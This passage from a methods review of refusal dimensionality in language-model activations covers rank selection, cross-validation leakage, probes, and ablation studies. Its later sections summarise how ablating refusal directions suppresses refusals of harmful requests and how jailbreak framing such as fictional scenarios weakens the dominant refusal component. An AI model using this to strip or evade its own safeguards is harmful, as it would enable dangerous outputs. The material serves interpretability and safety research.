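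Entrywise hold-out on activation differences tests whether the components can fill in missing entries for requests already used to fit them. Every request has most of its entries in the training data, so a low error doesn't establish that the components describe new requests.

### Unusual requests

All these methods add up squared errors, so a few extreme values can determine the result. Roy, Ghosh and Basu (2025), in *Robust Rank Estimation for Noisy Matrices*, propose a criterion called DICMR to reduce this effect. For each rank, it adds a penalty that grows with the rank to a measure of the approximation's error, and it selects the rank with the smallest sum, without holding out any data. The error measure gives less weight to entries far from the approximation. A parameter between 0 and 1 controls how much less, and the measure approaches ordinary squared error as the parameter approaches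 0.

Roy and colleagues report that DICMR was about as accurate in simulations as cross-validation with a robust form of SVD, and needed much less computation. Their argument about computation relies partly on counting every possible block of a given size, and there are a great many. Owen and Perry's version of cross-validation, which can split the rows and columns into two groups each, then needs only four SVDs, though each would be slower with a robust SVD.

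DICMR assumes the noise is independent across entries, apart from a sparse set of outliers, so it should help when a few entries are extreme. It was not designed for correlations between coordinates. A simpler check is to repeat the bi-cross-validation without the requests that contribute most to the error and see whether the chosen rank changes.

### Choosing a rank from a flat curve

With real data, the error curve often has no clear minimum. Owen and Perry applied their method to gene activity in 133 tissue samples, measured at 44,928 points. The error fell quickly over the first few ranks and then became almost flat, with its minimum at rank 41. With a slightly different sample, the minimum might well have been at another rank.

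The one-standard-error rule is a common way of handling this. The researcher finds the rank with the lowest average error, calculates the standard error of that average over the folds (the groups held out in turn), and chooses the smallest rank whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest. Suppose the errors, as a share of the error at rank 0, are as follows:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
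|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Held-out error is lowest at rank 4. If the standard error there is 0.02, any error up to 0.61 is acceptable, so the rule selects rank 3.

*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), which predicts brain activity from a language model's representations, uses a fixed tolerance instead. It defines the "saturation rank" as the smallest rank at which performance reaches 99% of its maximum. The paper applies this requirement to five percentiles of performance over the brain signals rather than to an average, and leaves out percentiles where prediction hardly works.

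In the table above, a 99% rule applied to the averages would select rank 4, because rank 3 predicts 40% of the squared size, which is less than 99% of the best rank's 41%. That rule treats a one-point difference the same whether the study has 50 requests or 50,000, whereas the one-standard-error rule becomes stricter as the data grow.

Neither rule shows that the components it drops are noise. Some folds are harder to predict than others at every rank, which inflates the standard error of the average. If rank 4 beat rank 3 by about 0.01 in every fold, the fourth component would clearly help, even though the rule drops it. Researchers should also report the difference in error between neighbouring ranks within each fold.

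A standard error computed from only four blocks is very imprecise. Repeating the procedure with new random splits averages out the variation due to how the requests were split, but it doesn't add requests, so dividing by the square root of the number of repeats would make the result look far more certain than it is.

### Requests, variants or both

When a study includes several variants of each request, a researcher can hold out requests, variants or both, and each choice tests a different kind of generalisation.

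| Held out | What the test shows | What training and test rows still share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Whether the components describe new requests in familiar variants | The average effect of each variant |
| Variants | Whether they describe new variants of familiar requests | Anything specific to a request that recurs across its variants |
| Both | Whether they describe new requests in new variants | Neither of these |

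To choose a rank, the researcher must always hold out coordinates as well as rows. Otherwise, each test row's reconstruction uses that row's own values, and the error never rises as the rank increases.

Holding out both requests and variants is the strictest test, but it uses less of the data. With 1,000 requests and 12 variants, holding out half of each leaves 3,000 of the 12,000 activation differences for training and 3,000 for testing. The other 6,000 combine a training request with a test variant or the reverse, so they belong in neither set.

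Cao found that four components accounted for 77 to 79% of the variance between system-prompt traits, but this was measured on the same 12 average shifts used to fit the components. It therefore can't show that four components would predict a new trait better than three or five. Holding out one trait from each family would test prediction of new traits from families already used in fitting. Holding out all the adversarial roles would be a harder test, because the components would be fitted only to benign roles and personality traits.

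Another arrangement tests how requests interact with variants. Each request has one row, which holds its activation differences for all the variants side by side, so 12 variants take up 12 × 4,096 columns. The held-out block A contains some of the requests and all 4,096 columns for one variant. B contains the same requests' differences under the other variants, and C contains the training requests' differences under the held-out variant.

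If the researcher first subtracts each column's average over the training requests, the rank-0 prediction is the variant's average effect. Lower held-out error at higher ranks would then mean that some variants' effects on a request help predict another variant's effect on the same request. Averaging over requests discards this pattern.

### Keeping paraphrases together

Paraphrases of one request share its topic and often its unusual features. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, a component that describes only that request will appear to generalise.

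If a dataset has 100 requests in ten paraphrases each, a random split of the 1,000 rows into halves has only a 2/1,024 chance, or about 0.2%, of putting all ten paraphrases of a given request in the same half. Nearly every request therefore appears in both halves. If each request has its own strong departure from the average, bi-cross-validation could find up to 100 components that predict the test rows well, none of which would help with a new request.

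Each request should be in the same fold as all its paraphrases, translations and system-prompt variants. Prompts that share a template or differ by only a word should also stay together. A component that describes a single group will then be absent from the training data whenever that group is held out, and the method will not count it. This is the right result if the goal is to count the components that apply to requests in general.

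The same problem can arise when a researcher computes something before splitting the data. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which studies how activations reflect a model's priorities, compares its own measure with a refusal direction. It estimates that direction from all the refusals and up to 4,000 other responses before splitting the requests, and acknowledges that this data may include the pair of priorities it is testing. Any leak would favour the refusal direction, so it would not explain a better result for the paper's own measure. A leak would matter much more if the paper claimed that the refusal direction generalises.

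*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) avoids such leaks by calculating every mean and standard deviation from the training fold alone and then applying them to the test fold. The average row used to centre a difference matrix should likewise come only from the training rows. Including test rows in the average has a small effect with 200 requests but can have a noticeable one with 12 traits, because each trait supplies a twelfth of the average.

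In a matrix like Labunets's, the same harmless average is subtracted from every row, so any error in that average is shared by the training and test rows. A component that represents only this error would therefore also predict the test rows. Computing separate averages from different harmless requests for training and testing prevents this.

### Choosing the layer and rank inside the training data

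Researchers often compute a result at every layer and report the best one. If a model has 32 layers that are equally good, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02, the best will look about 0.04 better than the true value by chance. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so this bias is usually smaller in practice, but searching over ranks as well makes it larger.

Nested cross-validation prevents this bias:

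1. Set aside one group of requests as the outer test fold.
2. Divide the remaining requests into inner folds, and use them to choose the layer and rank.
3. Refit the components on all the remaining requests at that layer and rank.
4. Measure the error on the outer test fold, then repeat with the next group.

When comparing layers, the researcher should divide each error by the error at rank 0, because activations can be much larger in some layers than in others. It also helps to report the layer and rank selected in each outer fold. If the selected ranks in five folds are 2, 3, 3, 7 and 12, the average error may be sound, but the researcher has not identified a rank.

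*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used this design, with five outer folds and three inner folds, to predict whether a model's answers were correct. It tried ten different numbers of dimensions, from 1 to 16. The results are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Nested | Standard, with the dimension fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 |

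The paper concludes that selection did not inflate its results. The comparison supports this only in part, because the standard analysis used a fixed dimension rather than the best of the ten. The outer folds kept related items together, but the paper describes the inner folds only as balanced by class. If related items were split between inner folds, the inner search could have favoured too many dimensions. The outer test would still measure accuracy fairly, but the selected range of 5 to 8 dimensions would be less reliable.

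Splitting the data does not remove bias from choices made before the split. *Skin-Deep* (2026), which looks for signs of fragile safety training in activations, includes a check that fits components on half of the prompts and measures the separation between groups on the other half. But it had already selected the layer and component for its peak results from the activations it inspected, and it notes that its statistical correction does not cover those results. Similarly, for each set of test problems, *Beyond Accuracy* reports its captured shares at the layer where one of them was lowest. This is a reasonable way to describe how capture varies over layers, but the share used to select the layer will tend to underestimate the share for new problems.

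### Whether the components are stable

Two halves of a dataset can give the same rank but different components. To check for this, a researcher can split the requests in half, compute k components from each half, and measure the angles between the two subspaces. If the columns of V and W hold the two sets of components, the singular values of VᵀW are the cosines of the k principal angles. The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already matched.

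Comparing subspaces is better than comparing components one by one. If two components have nearly equal singular values, a slight change in the data can rotate them within the plane they span, so that neither resembles its counterpart from the other half of the data. The plane may hardly move, in which case the principal angles between the two halves' planes will be small.

*Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of steering a model towards particular languages, summarises the angles in one score:

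stability = 1 − average of sin(angle)

The average covers all the angles and repeated samples of the data, so different sets of angles can give the same score. For example, angles of 5°, 10° and 80° give a stability of about 0.58, and so do three angles of 24.5°. In the first case, two dimensions are reproducible and the third is not, while in the second, all three are moderately stable. Reporting each angle is more informative.

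The paper compares the subspace from each bootstrap sample (drawn at random with replacement) with a reference subspace. If the reference comes from the same prompts, the two subspaces share data and will look more alike than subspaces from separate halves of the prompts.

Comparing separate halves errs in the other direction, because each estimate uses only half the data and both contain errors. The table applies the white-noise formula for a component's accuracy to a matrix of 200 requests and 4,096 coordinates. The last column multiplies the two halves' cosines with the true direction, which assumes their errors are unrelated.

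| True singular value in the full matrix | Cosine of full estimate with true direction | Cosine between the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| 60σ | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 100σ | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 200σ | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The estimate from all the data can therefore be fairly accurate even if the cosine between halves is 0.54. That cosine is also far above chance for the full 4,096-dimensional space, where the largest cosine between two random four-dimensional subspaces would be roughly 0.06. But if the activations vary mainly along 100 directions, random subspaces within those directions could reach about 0.4, which would be a fairer baseline.

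*Extreme value theory for singular subspace estimation in the matrix denoising model* (Chang and Cape, 2025) gives a formal test for subspaces. The test rotates an estimated set of singular vectors to match a hypothesised set as closely as possible, then uses the largest difference in any row as its statistic. This detects changes confined to a few rows better than a sum over all rows does. For components in activation space, each row corresponds to one coordinate, so the test could show that a few coordinates account for a mismatch. However, it compares an estimate with a fixed subspace and assumes Gaussian noise that is independent between rows, so it would need to be extended to compare two noisy estimates, each from half of a set of activations.

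Random halves of the requests contain similar mixtures of topics, so they test only whether there are enough requests to estimate the components. Dividing the requests by topic, such as cybercrime in one half and weapons in the other, tests whether the components carry over to other topics. If the angles are small for random halves but large for halves divided by topic, the components are well estimated but specific to the topics in the dataset.

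## Do a few components predict whether the model refuses?

A component can stand well above the noise and appear in both halves of the data but be unrelated to refusal, because SVD uses only the activations. To test whether the components are related to refusal, a researcher records whether the model refused each request and measures how well the components predict refusal.

### Drawing a prediction curve

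Let yᵢ be 1 if the model refused request i and 0 if it answered. The researcher can then build a curve as follows:

1. Divide the requests into training and test folds, with all paraphrases of a request in the same fold.
2. Compute the average row and the components v₁, v₂, … from the training requests alone.
3. Give every request a score on each component, sᵢⱼ = vⱼ·(mᵢ − training average).
4. Fit a logistic classifier to the training requests, using the first k scores.
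5. Apply the classifier to the test requests, measure its error, and repeat for each k.

The classifier turns the scores into a probability of refusal, pᵢ:

log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = b₀ + b₁sᵢ₁ + … + bₖsᵢₖ

Unlike reconstruction error, prediction error can rise with k even if the researcher holds out only rows. The scores use a test request's activation but not whether the model refused it, so adding a component unrelated to refusal can make the predictions worse.

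One useful measure of error is log loss, the average of −log(probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome). If the classifier gives a 90% chance of refusal, the loss is 0.11 when the model refuses and 2.30 when it answers. With no components (k = 0), the classifier predicts the training set's refusal rate for every request, which gives a loss of 0.69 if the model refuses half of them.

AUC is the chance that a refused request scores above an answered one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every log-odds value would leave the AUC unchanged but could raise the log loss a lot. With few training requests, extra components tend to make a classifier overconfident, so log loss may start to rise while AUC is still flat.

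### A large component that predicts nothing

Suppose centred activations vary along two directions. The first component has variance 100 and reflects the length of the request, which has no effect on refusal. The second has variance 1, and the model refuses exactly when the score on it is positive.

| Components used | Share of variance | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 |

The effective rank at 95% is 1, but that one component does not predict whether the model refuses. A researcher who kept only that component would conclude that the activations contain no information about refusal.

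A difference in means can also give a direction that separates the groups poorly here. If the scores follow normal distributions, the true difference between refused and answered requests is 1.6 along the second component and zero along the first. With 100 requests in each group, chance produces a difference along the first component with a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/100), or 1.4. An error of one standard deviation turns the estimated direction by about 41°. The AUC along that direction is only about 0.55, because request length varies so much that even a moderate weight on it hides most of the difference between the groups.

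Dividing each coordinate of the mean difference by that component's variance would raise the AUC above 0.99. Fitting a logistic regression makes a similar correction.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) keeps only the first 64 principal components for its probes, arguing that later ones explain too little variance to add much. It reports that a mean-difference probe did about as well with 64 components as with the full activations. But that probe's scores depend mostly on high-variance components, so the result may not apply to the paper's logistic classifiers, which get the same cut but can make better use of low-variance components. In the example above, keeping one component would lower the mean-difference probe's AUC only from 0.55 to 0.5, but it would lower the logistic classifier's from about 1 to 0.5.

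### Several components can make up one direction

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives a full curve of AUC against the number of principal components, but for deception instead of refusal. It covers four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the AUC of a logistic classifier that uses the first k components at the best layer.

| Model size | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
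|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.609 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.977 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 4B | 0.661 | 0.963 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 12B | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.938 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| 27B | 0.672 | 0.819 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Only the 4B model reached an AUC above 0.95 with three components. The gains from adding more components can matter, although they look small because AUC cannot exceed 1. In the 1B model, going from 10 to 20 components cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 2.3% to 0.4%.

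A linear probe on the full activations reached at least 0.999 in every model. This probe uses just one direction, as the k = 1 probe does. The paper therefore goes too far in taking the gap between the two results as evidence that the deception signal has several dimensions. The curve shows that the full probe's direction combines several principal components, and the largest component is a poor substitute for it.

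Small neural networks, which could have combined several directions nonlinearly, scored between 0.998 and 1.000. They offered no clear improvement over a single direction, although scores this close to 1 leave little room for improvement. A study of refusal should likewise report both how many components the classifier needs and how many separate directions it uses.

### Choosing components for prediction

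Supervised methods use the outcomes to choose the components, so they can find a small but predictive direction early. The most common is partial least squares (PLS). Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, describe a version for one outcome. If X is the centred matrix of activations and y the centred outcome, each step consists of these calculations:

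1. Take the direction w proportional to Xᵀy, scaled to length one. This direction has the largest covariance with the outcome.
2. Compute every request's score along it, t = Xw.
3. Regress y on t to get a coefficient q, and subtract the prediction qt from y.
4. Subtract from each column of X the part that t predicts, then return to step 1.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the first PLS direction turns out to be familiar. If r is the fraction of the n requests that the model refused, then

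Xᵀy = n·r(1 − r)·(average refused activation − average answered activation)

The first PLS component is therefore the difference in mean activation between refused and answered requests. Later components correct it for the variance and correlations of the activations, as dividing by variance did in the example.

The number of PLS components can exceed the number of directions the outcome depends on. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki give an example in which two coordinates each have variance 1, their covariance is 1/2, and the outcome is the first coordinate plus noise. The outcome depends only on the direction (1, 0), but the first PLS direction is proportional to (1, 1/2) because the second coordinate correlates with the first. PLS needs a second component to correct this. In their simulations with one true direction, cross-validation typically chose five or six components for real word embeddings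 and two for independent random features.

Reduced-rank regression, the method in the neuroscience tutorial described earlier, is suited to several outcomes at once. Suppose Y records the model's decisions on n requests under 12 system prompts, and X holds the activations on the same requests without a system prompt. The method looks for a coefficient matrix B of rank k that minimises the squared error of

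Y ≈ XB

The solution starts from an unrestricted least-squares fit. Projecting the fitted coefficients onto the first k right singular vectors of the fitted values gives the best coefficient matrix of rank k. A rank of 1 would mean a single direction in activation space predicts the decisions under all 12 prompts, possibly with different strengths. The rank cannot exceed the number of outcomes, so with a single yes-or-no outcome it is at most 1 and can't be used to determine how many dimensions the refusal representation has.

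With 200 requests and 4,096 coordinates, the unrestricted fit can reproduce the training outcomes exactly, even if they are random. The researcher therefore has to reduce the activations to fewer components before fitting or penalise large coefficients during the fit. Reducing the activations by SVD again risks discarding a small component that determines refusal.

### Testing each component on held-out data

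A prediction curve shows how well k components do together. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also propose a test of whether each PLS component adds anything to the ones before it:

1. Split the data once, at random.
2. Standardise the variables and fit K PLS components, using only the training half.
3. Apply the fitted components to the held-out half. For component h, this gives each row a score tₕ and the error left by the earlier components, eₕ₋₁ = y − q₁t₁ − … − qₕ₋₁tₕ₋₁.
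4. Calculate the correlation between tₕ and eₕ₋₁ over the held-out rows, and its one-sided p-value.
5. Test the components in order, and stop at the first whose p-value exceeds the chosen level, such as 5%.

A component passes if it predicts part of what the earlier ones missed. Because the procedure stops at the first failure, it can keep a useless component only if the first useless one passes by chance. The probability of keeping any useless component is therefore at most 5% if the rows are independent and the data are Gaussian.

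Refusal outcomes are 0 or 1, so they are not Gaussian. The researcher can instead shuffle the held-out errors among the rows many times and compare the real correlation with the shuffled ones. The rows must still be independent, so ten paraphrases of one request can't be treated as ten observations.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki demonstrate the test on 13,365 English words, using 300-dimensional word embeddings to predict people's ratings of how pleasant each word is. The last column below is calculated from the correlations, assuming each component receives its best weight.

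| Component | Held-out correlation with remaining error | Total variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.741 | 54.9% |
| 2 | 0.341 | 60.2% |
| 3 | 0.205 | 61.8% |
| 4 | 0.108 | 62.3% |
| 5 | 0.057 | 62.4% |

All five components passed. The fifth added only about a tenth of a percentage point, which was detectable only with a sample as large as the 6,683 held-out words. With 100 held-out requests, a correlation would have to reach about 0.17 to pass at the 5% level, so the test would have stopped after the third component even with the same correlations. Because the number of components that pass depends heavily on sample size, researchers should report the correlations as well as the number.

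Lenartowicz and Plisiecki offer a fast test that averages over many random splits. They recommend its standard form only for data with at least 25 rows and a stable rank of at least 3 after standardising the columns. Activations with one dominant component would not meet the second condition. Their proof for later components covers only the single split, and choosing the best of several splits would invalidate it. They did not try the method on language models' internal activations, so using it to study refusal would require separate checks.

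### Predicting a change of decision

When a study has two variants of each request, the researcher can test whether the shift in activations predicts a change in the model's decision. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are aᵢ + w·h, where aᵢ is a constant for request i. If the model refuses exactly one of the forms A and B, the probability that it refuses B is

1/(1 + exp(−w·(hᵢB − hᵢA)))

The constant aᵢ cancels, so anything that makes the model equally more likely to refuse both forms has no effect on the prediction. To draw a curve over k, the researcher replaces the full shift with its scores on the first k components of the training shifts. An added constant allows for any general effect of form B that is not reflected in those scores.

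This analysis uses only requests on which the decision changed, which may be few. The traits in Cao's study reversed an average of 12.4% of Llama's decisions on harmful requests, so 1,000 such requests would supply about 124 usable pairs per trait on average.

Predicting whether the decision changes at all is harder, because it also depends on where the request's activation was before the shift. If the model refuses whenever an activation's projection is above zero, a shift of 2 changes the decision for a request that starts at −1 but not for one that starts at −5. The classifier therefore needs the starting scores as well as the shift.

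The approach extends to more than two forms. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) predicts whether a model's attempts at a problem are correct. It subtracts each problem's average activation, keeps all attempts at a problem in the same fold, and measures how often a passing attempt scores above a failing attempt at the same problem. The equivalent for refusal would compare refused and answered variants of the same request, so a classifier could not succeed merely by recognising the topic.

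### Other ways to predict refusal

A component can have a high AUC for refusal without reflecting the decision to refuse. The most important alternative is that it reflects whether the request is harmful. Suppose a model refuses 450 of 500 harmful requests and 25 of 500 harmless ones. A classifier that only identifies which requests are harmful has an AUC of 0.93 for refusal. Among the harmful requests alone, its AUC is 0.5, so it does no better than chance at predicting which of them the model will refuse.

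Researchers should therefore calculate the curve separately for harmful and harmless requests, keeping the 50 harmful requests that the model answered and the 25 harmless ones it refused.

Differences between prompt variants create a similar problem. If a model refuses 90% of requests under one system prompt and 50% of the same requests under another, predicting refusal from the system prompt alone gives an AUC of 0.74. Activations probably make system prompts easy to tell apart, so a component could reach this score without carrying any information about individual requests. Giving each variant its own constant in the classifier and comparing requests only within a variant removes this advantage.

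Class imbalance mainly distorts accuracy. If the model refuses 95% of requests, a classifier that always predicts refusal is 95% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5. The precision of an AUC estimate still depends on the size of the smaller group. With 190 refusals and 10 answers, an AUC near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish most neighbouring values of k.

Simple properties of the prompt can also predict the outcome. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUC of 0.881 whether a model's code would pass its tests, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. The paper therefore also fits its probe after regressing each activation coordinate on prompt length and subtracting the prediction. This removes only the linear effect of length.

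A more direct method for a curve over k is to include length, topic and other prompt features in the classifier from k = 0, so that any fall in log loss shows what the components add to those features. But the model computes its activations from the prompt, so a more capable text classifier might make the same predictions. Beating a prompt baseline therefore shows only that the activations provide information the baseline did not capture.

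### A probe that reads the opening words

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied strict prompt baselines to a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question it cannot answer instead of giving a wrong answer. The study tested three small models. Its main dataset has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema: 143 concern well-known facts and 153 obscure ones from before the models' training cutoff, and 488 concern later events.

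Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. Kazei trained a probe at each layer to separate the refusals from the wrong answers. The probe was a logistic classifier on 16 principal components of the standardised activation at the last prompt token, with five-fold cross-validation. Kazei compared it with four classifiers that used only the prompt. One used words and word pairs, and the others used features such as length and the year mentioned, with or without the question's domain and category.

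The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two rows come from other collections of factual questions, from which Kazei sampled equal numbers of refusals and other responses.

| Model and questions | Majority class | Best prompt baseline | Probe | Margin over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, main dataset | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, only events after the cutoff | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | 9.6 |
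| Gemma 2 2B, main dataset | 53.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, main dataset | 91.9 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 50.0 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 50.0 | 64.8 | 90.2 | 25.4 |

Llama's probe had the highest accuracy on the main dataset but the smallest margin over predicting refusals from the prompt alone. Llama refused nearly every question about later events that it didn't answer correctly, so the prompt was almost enough to predict its refusals. On the balanced collections, the probe had a large advantage.

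The second row comes closest to predicting refusal among harmful requests alone. All of Qwen's refusals were to questions about later events, so a probe on the full set could succeed partly by recognising such questions. Among those questions alone, the margin was slightly larger, at 9.6 points, which is good evidence that the probe used more than the date.

The size of the margin is less certain. Qwen3-1.7B graded the answers itself, and when Kazei used stricter labels from a Gemini system with web search, the margin over the word-based baseline on the main dataset fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points. Many questions also came from shared templates, and questions from the same template could fall in different folds. Kazei argues that this overlap would help the prompt baselines at least as much as the probe, but did not use grouped folds to test this.

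A few components seem to be enough for much of the prediction. At layer 18 of Qwen, the first two principal components gave an accuracy of 86.9%, already above the best prompt baseline. Kazei also varied the number of components from 4 to 64 and found that peak accuracy for each target varied by at most about five points. This supports the claim that the main results do not depend on using exactly 16 components, but five points is a large part of a 7.4-point margin, so the sweep doesn't settle how many the probe needs.

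At Qwen's final layer, the plane of the first two components contained 96% of the length of the mean difference between refusals and wrong answers, but only 47% of the length of the probe's direction. The two directions were 63° apart. As in the example with variances of 100 and 1, the probe gave more weight to smaller components than the mean difference did. The accuracy of the two-component classifier suggests that much of the difference between the two directions may have had little effect on prediction, although that accuracy was measured at an earlier layer.

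Kazei then passed the probe's direction through the model's output layer to see which tokens scored highest. The top ten were all versions of "as", and nearly all of Qwen's refusals began with phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe was therefore detecting, at least in large part, the word the model was about to write. This is unsurprising at the final layer, because the output layer computes the scores for the next word directly from that layer's activation.

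A reply can begin like a refusal and still answer the question. In a sample of 12 questions that Llama answered incorrectly, every reply did this. A probe for the opening words would wrongly count these replies as refusals.

The opening words may also affect the rank. Near the output, a classifier may need only one direction to predict refusals if the model starts them all with the same word, but more if the model has five common openings, even if the earlier decision to refuse involves only one. A researcher could separate the effect of the opening words from that of the decision by including the probability of each common opening in the classifier at k = 0 and checking whether the components still improve the prediction. Repeating the test at earlier layers would also help, since those activations are further from the choice of the first word.

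## How many dimensions does refusal have when researchers intervene?

Components that predict refusal, such as those Kazei's probe uses, may not cause it. Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the model's activations along that direction while it processes a request, then checking whether it still refuses.

### Ablation as a measurement

To ablate k directions, a researcher takes k orthogonal vectors of length one, places them in the columns of a matrix U, and replaces each activation h with

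h − UUᵀh

Uᵀh lists the activation's coordinates along the k directions. Multiplying by U turns the list back into a vector, which the formula subtracts from h. If h = (3, 4, 5), ablating the first axis gives (0, 4, 5), and ablating the first two gives (0, 0, 5). Rotating the columns of U within the subspace they span leaves UUᵀ unchanged, so the result of an ablation depends on the subspace and not on the directions chosen to span it.

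The causal rank is the number of removed directions, k, at which the refusal rate on harmful requests falls below a stated level, such as 5%. Like the effective rank, it depends on the threshold, so a plot of the refusal rate against k is more informative than the single number. The refusal rate can also rise as k increases, because a newly removed direction may have been suppressing refusal.

The order in which directions are ablated also matters. Suppose a model's refusals depend on one direction r, which is an equal mixture of ten SVD components. Ablating r stops refusal at k = 1. Ablating the ten components in order of singular value removes a tenth of the refusal signal each time, so refusal may persist until k is close to 10. A curve over SVD components therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of dimensions needed, since ablating a smaller subspace that isn't aligned with the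 components might also stop refusal.

The result also depends on where researchers ablate, what value they substitute, and how they identify refusals. Later layers may write the same information again, so researchers usually ablate at many layers, and "one direction" then means the same direction removed many times. Ablation sets the coordinate along that direction to zero, which may be far enough from its usual value to disrupt the model in ways unrelated to refusal. A study that identifies refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" will count a garbled reply as a non-refusal.

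### The single-direction result

The best-known result is from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that ablating one difference-in-means direction was enough to suppress most refusals of harmful requests in 13 open chat models. Adding the same direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those too. Wang and colleagues count the dimensions needed both to induce and to suppress a behaviour. By that standard, refusal in these models has a steering dimensionality of 1.

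The result shows that each of those models has a sufficient direction. It leaves open whether other directions would also be sufficient, and whether the same direction controls refusals made for reasons other than harm. Most later studies address one of these two questions.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other sufficient directions. They optimised directions for their effect on the model's behaviour instead of averaging activations. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal more likely, and ablating it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests but barely changed its answers to harmless ones.

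They then extended the search to cones. Given orthogonal directions b₁ to b_N, the cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

A two-dimensional cone of this kind is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. The team wanted every direction in the cone to qualify by itself, and checked this by drawing 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions weakened as the team added dimensions, and weakened faster in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

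The dimension of a cone describes how varied the sufficient directions are, which is different from causal rank. If a researcher can stop refusal by ablating any single direction in a five-dimensional cone, the causal rank for stopping refusal is 1, not 5.

A cone can arise even when the model's decision depends on a single quantity. For example, a model might refuse when x + y is above 5, with harmful requests at (4, 4) and harmless ones near (0, 0). Ablating the x-axis from a harmful request leaves (0, 4), which sums to 4, so the model answers. Ablating the y-axis also leaves a sum of 4, and ablating any direction between the axes leaves a sum between 0 and 4. Adding any of these directions raises x + y. The whole quarter-plane therefore qualifies as a cone.

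The example also suggests why a cone can have only a limited number of dimensions. With a third coordinate, the harmful activation would be (4, 4, 4), and ablating one axis would leave a total of 8, so the model would still refuse. Each extra dimension works only if the refusals are close enough to the threshold for a smaller removal to prevent them.

### Orthogonal directions that affect one another

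In the example, two separate computations earlier in the model might produce x and y. Refusal would then have two causes, despite the single threshold. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore tested whether their directions were independent.

Orthogonality does not settle this. If r and v are at right angles, ablating v leaves the activation's coordinate along r unchanged at that layer:

rᵀ(h − vvᵀh) = rᵀh

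But if a later layer uses v to compute what it writes along r, ablating v early will weaken r later. The team optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one reduced the other in later layers.

They proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating one does not change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer. When they added this requirement to the search, they still found several directions in each model that suppressed refusal much more than random vectors did, though each new direction was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed more refusals. Ablating four had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone, and adding more than four helped only slightly. Combining difference-in-means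 directions from several layers did not produce a similar improvement.

This is good evidence that more than one signal contributes to refusal. The search kept the new directions independent of the difference-in-means direction, so ablating them suppressed refusals while leaving that direction at about its normal strength. The difference-in-means direction is therefore not always enough to produce a refusal. But the search enforced independence only at the last token of the prompt, so that direction may have weakened at other positions. The search also optimised all the new directions towards the same target replies, which the team says may have kept it from finding more distinct mechanisms.

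Pan and colleagues found a similar arrangement using SVD. In later layers of the Llama model they had trained to refuse jailbreaks, the dominant component predicted refusal about as well as a probe did. Smaller components corresponded to features of the jailbreaks. Using a handwritten prompt that combined several jailbreak techniques, they traced each component to the words that contributed most to it.

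| Component at layer 14 | Words or parts of words that contributed most | Contribution to the dominant component at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.52 |
| 2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.11 |
| 5 | parts of "ChatGPT", the role the prompt assigns | 0.09 |
| 6 | "happy", "help", from the reply the prompt asks for | 0.09 |

The harmful subject contributed by far the most to the dominant component, while the fictional framing made a negative contribution, weakening it. These values come from tracing contributions on one prompt, without changing any activations. Pan and colleagues also removed the sixth component while the model was generating replies. They associate this component with recognising jailbreaks produced by PAIR, an automated method of writing them. On their account, the smaller components help determine which prompts trigger the dominant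 one, so their number partly depends on how many kinds of jailbreak are in the data.

### Refusals for different reasons

A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as being unable to carry out a request. Removing its representation of danger will leave those refusals in place. Researchers can detect this only if they test both dangerous requests and requests the model can't carry out.

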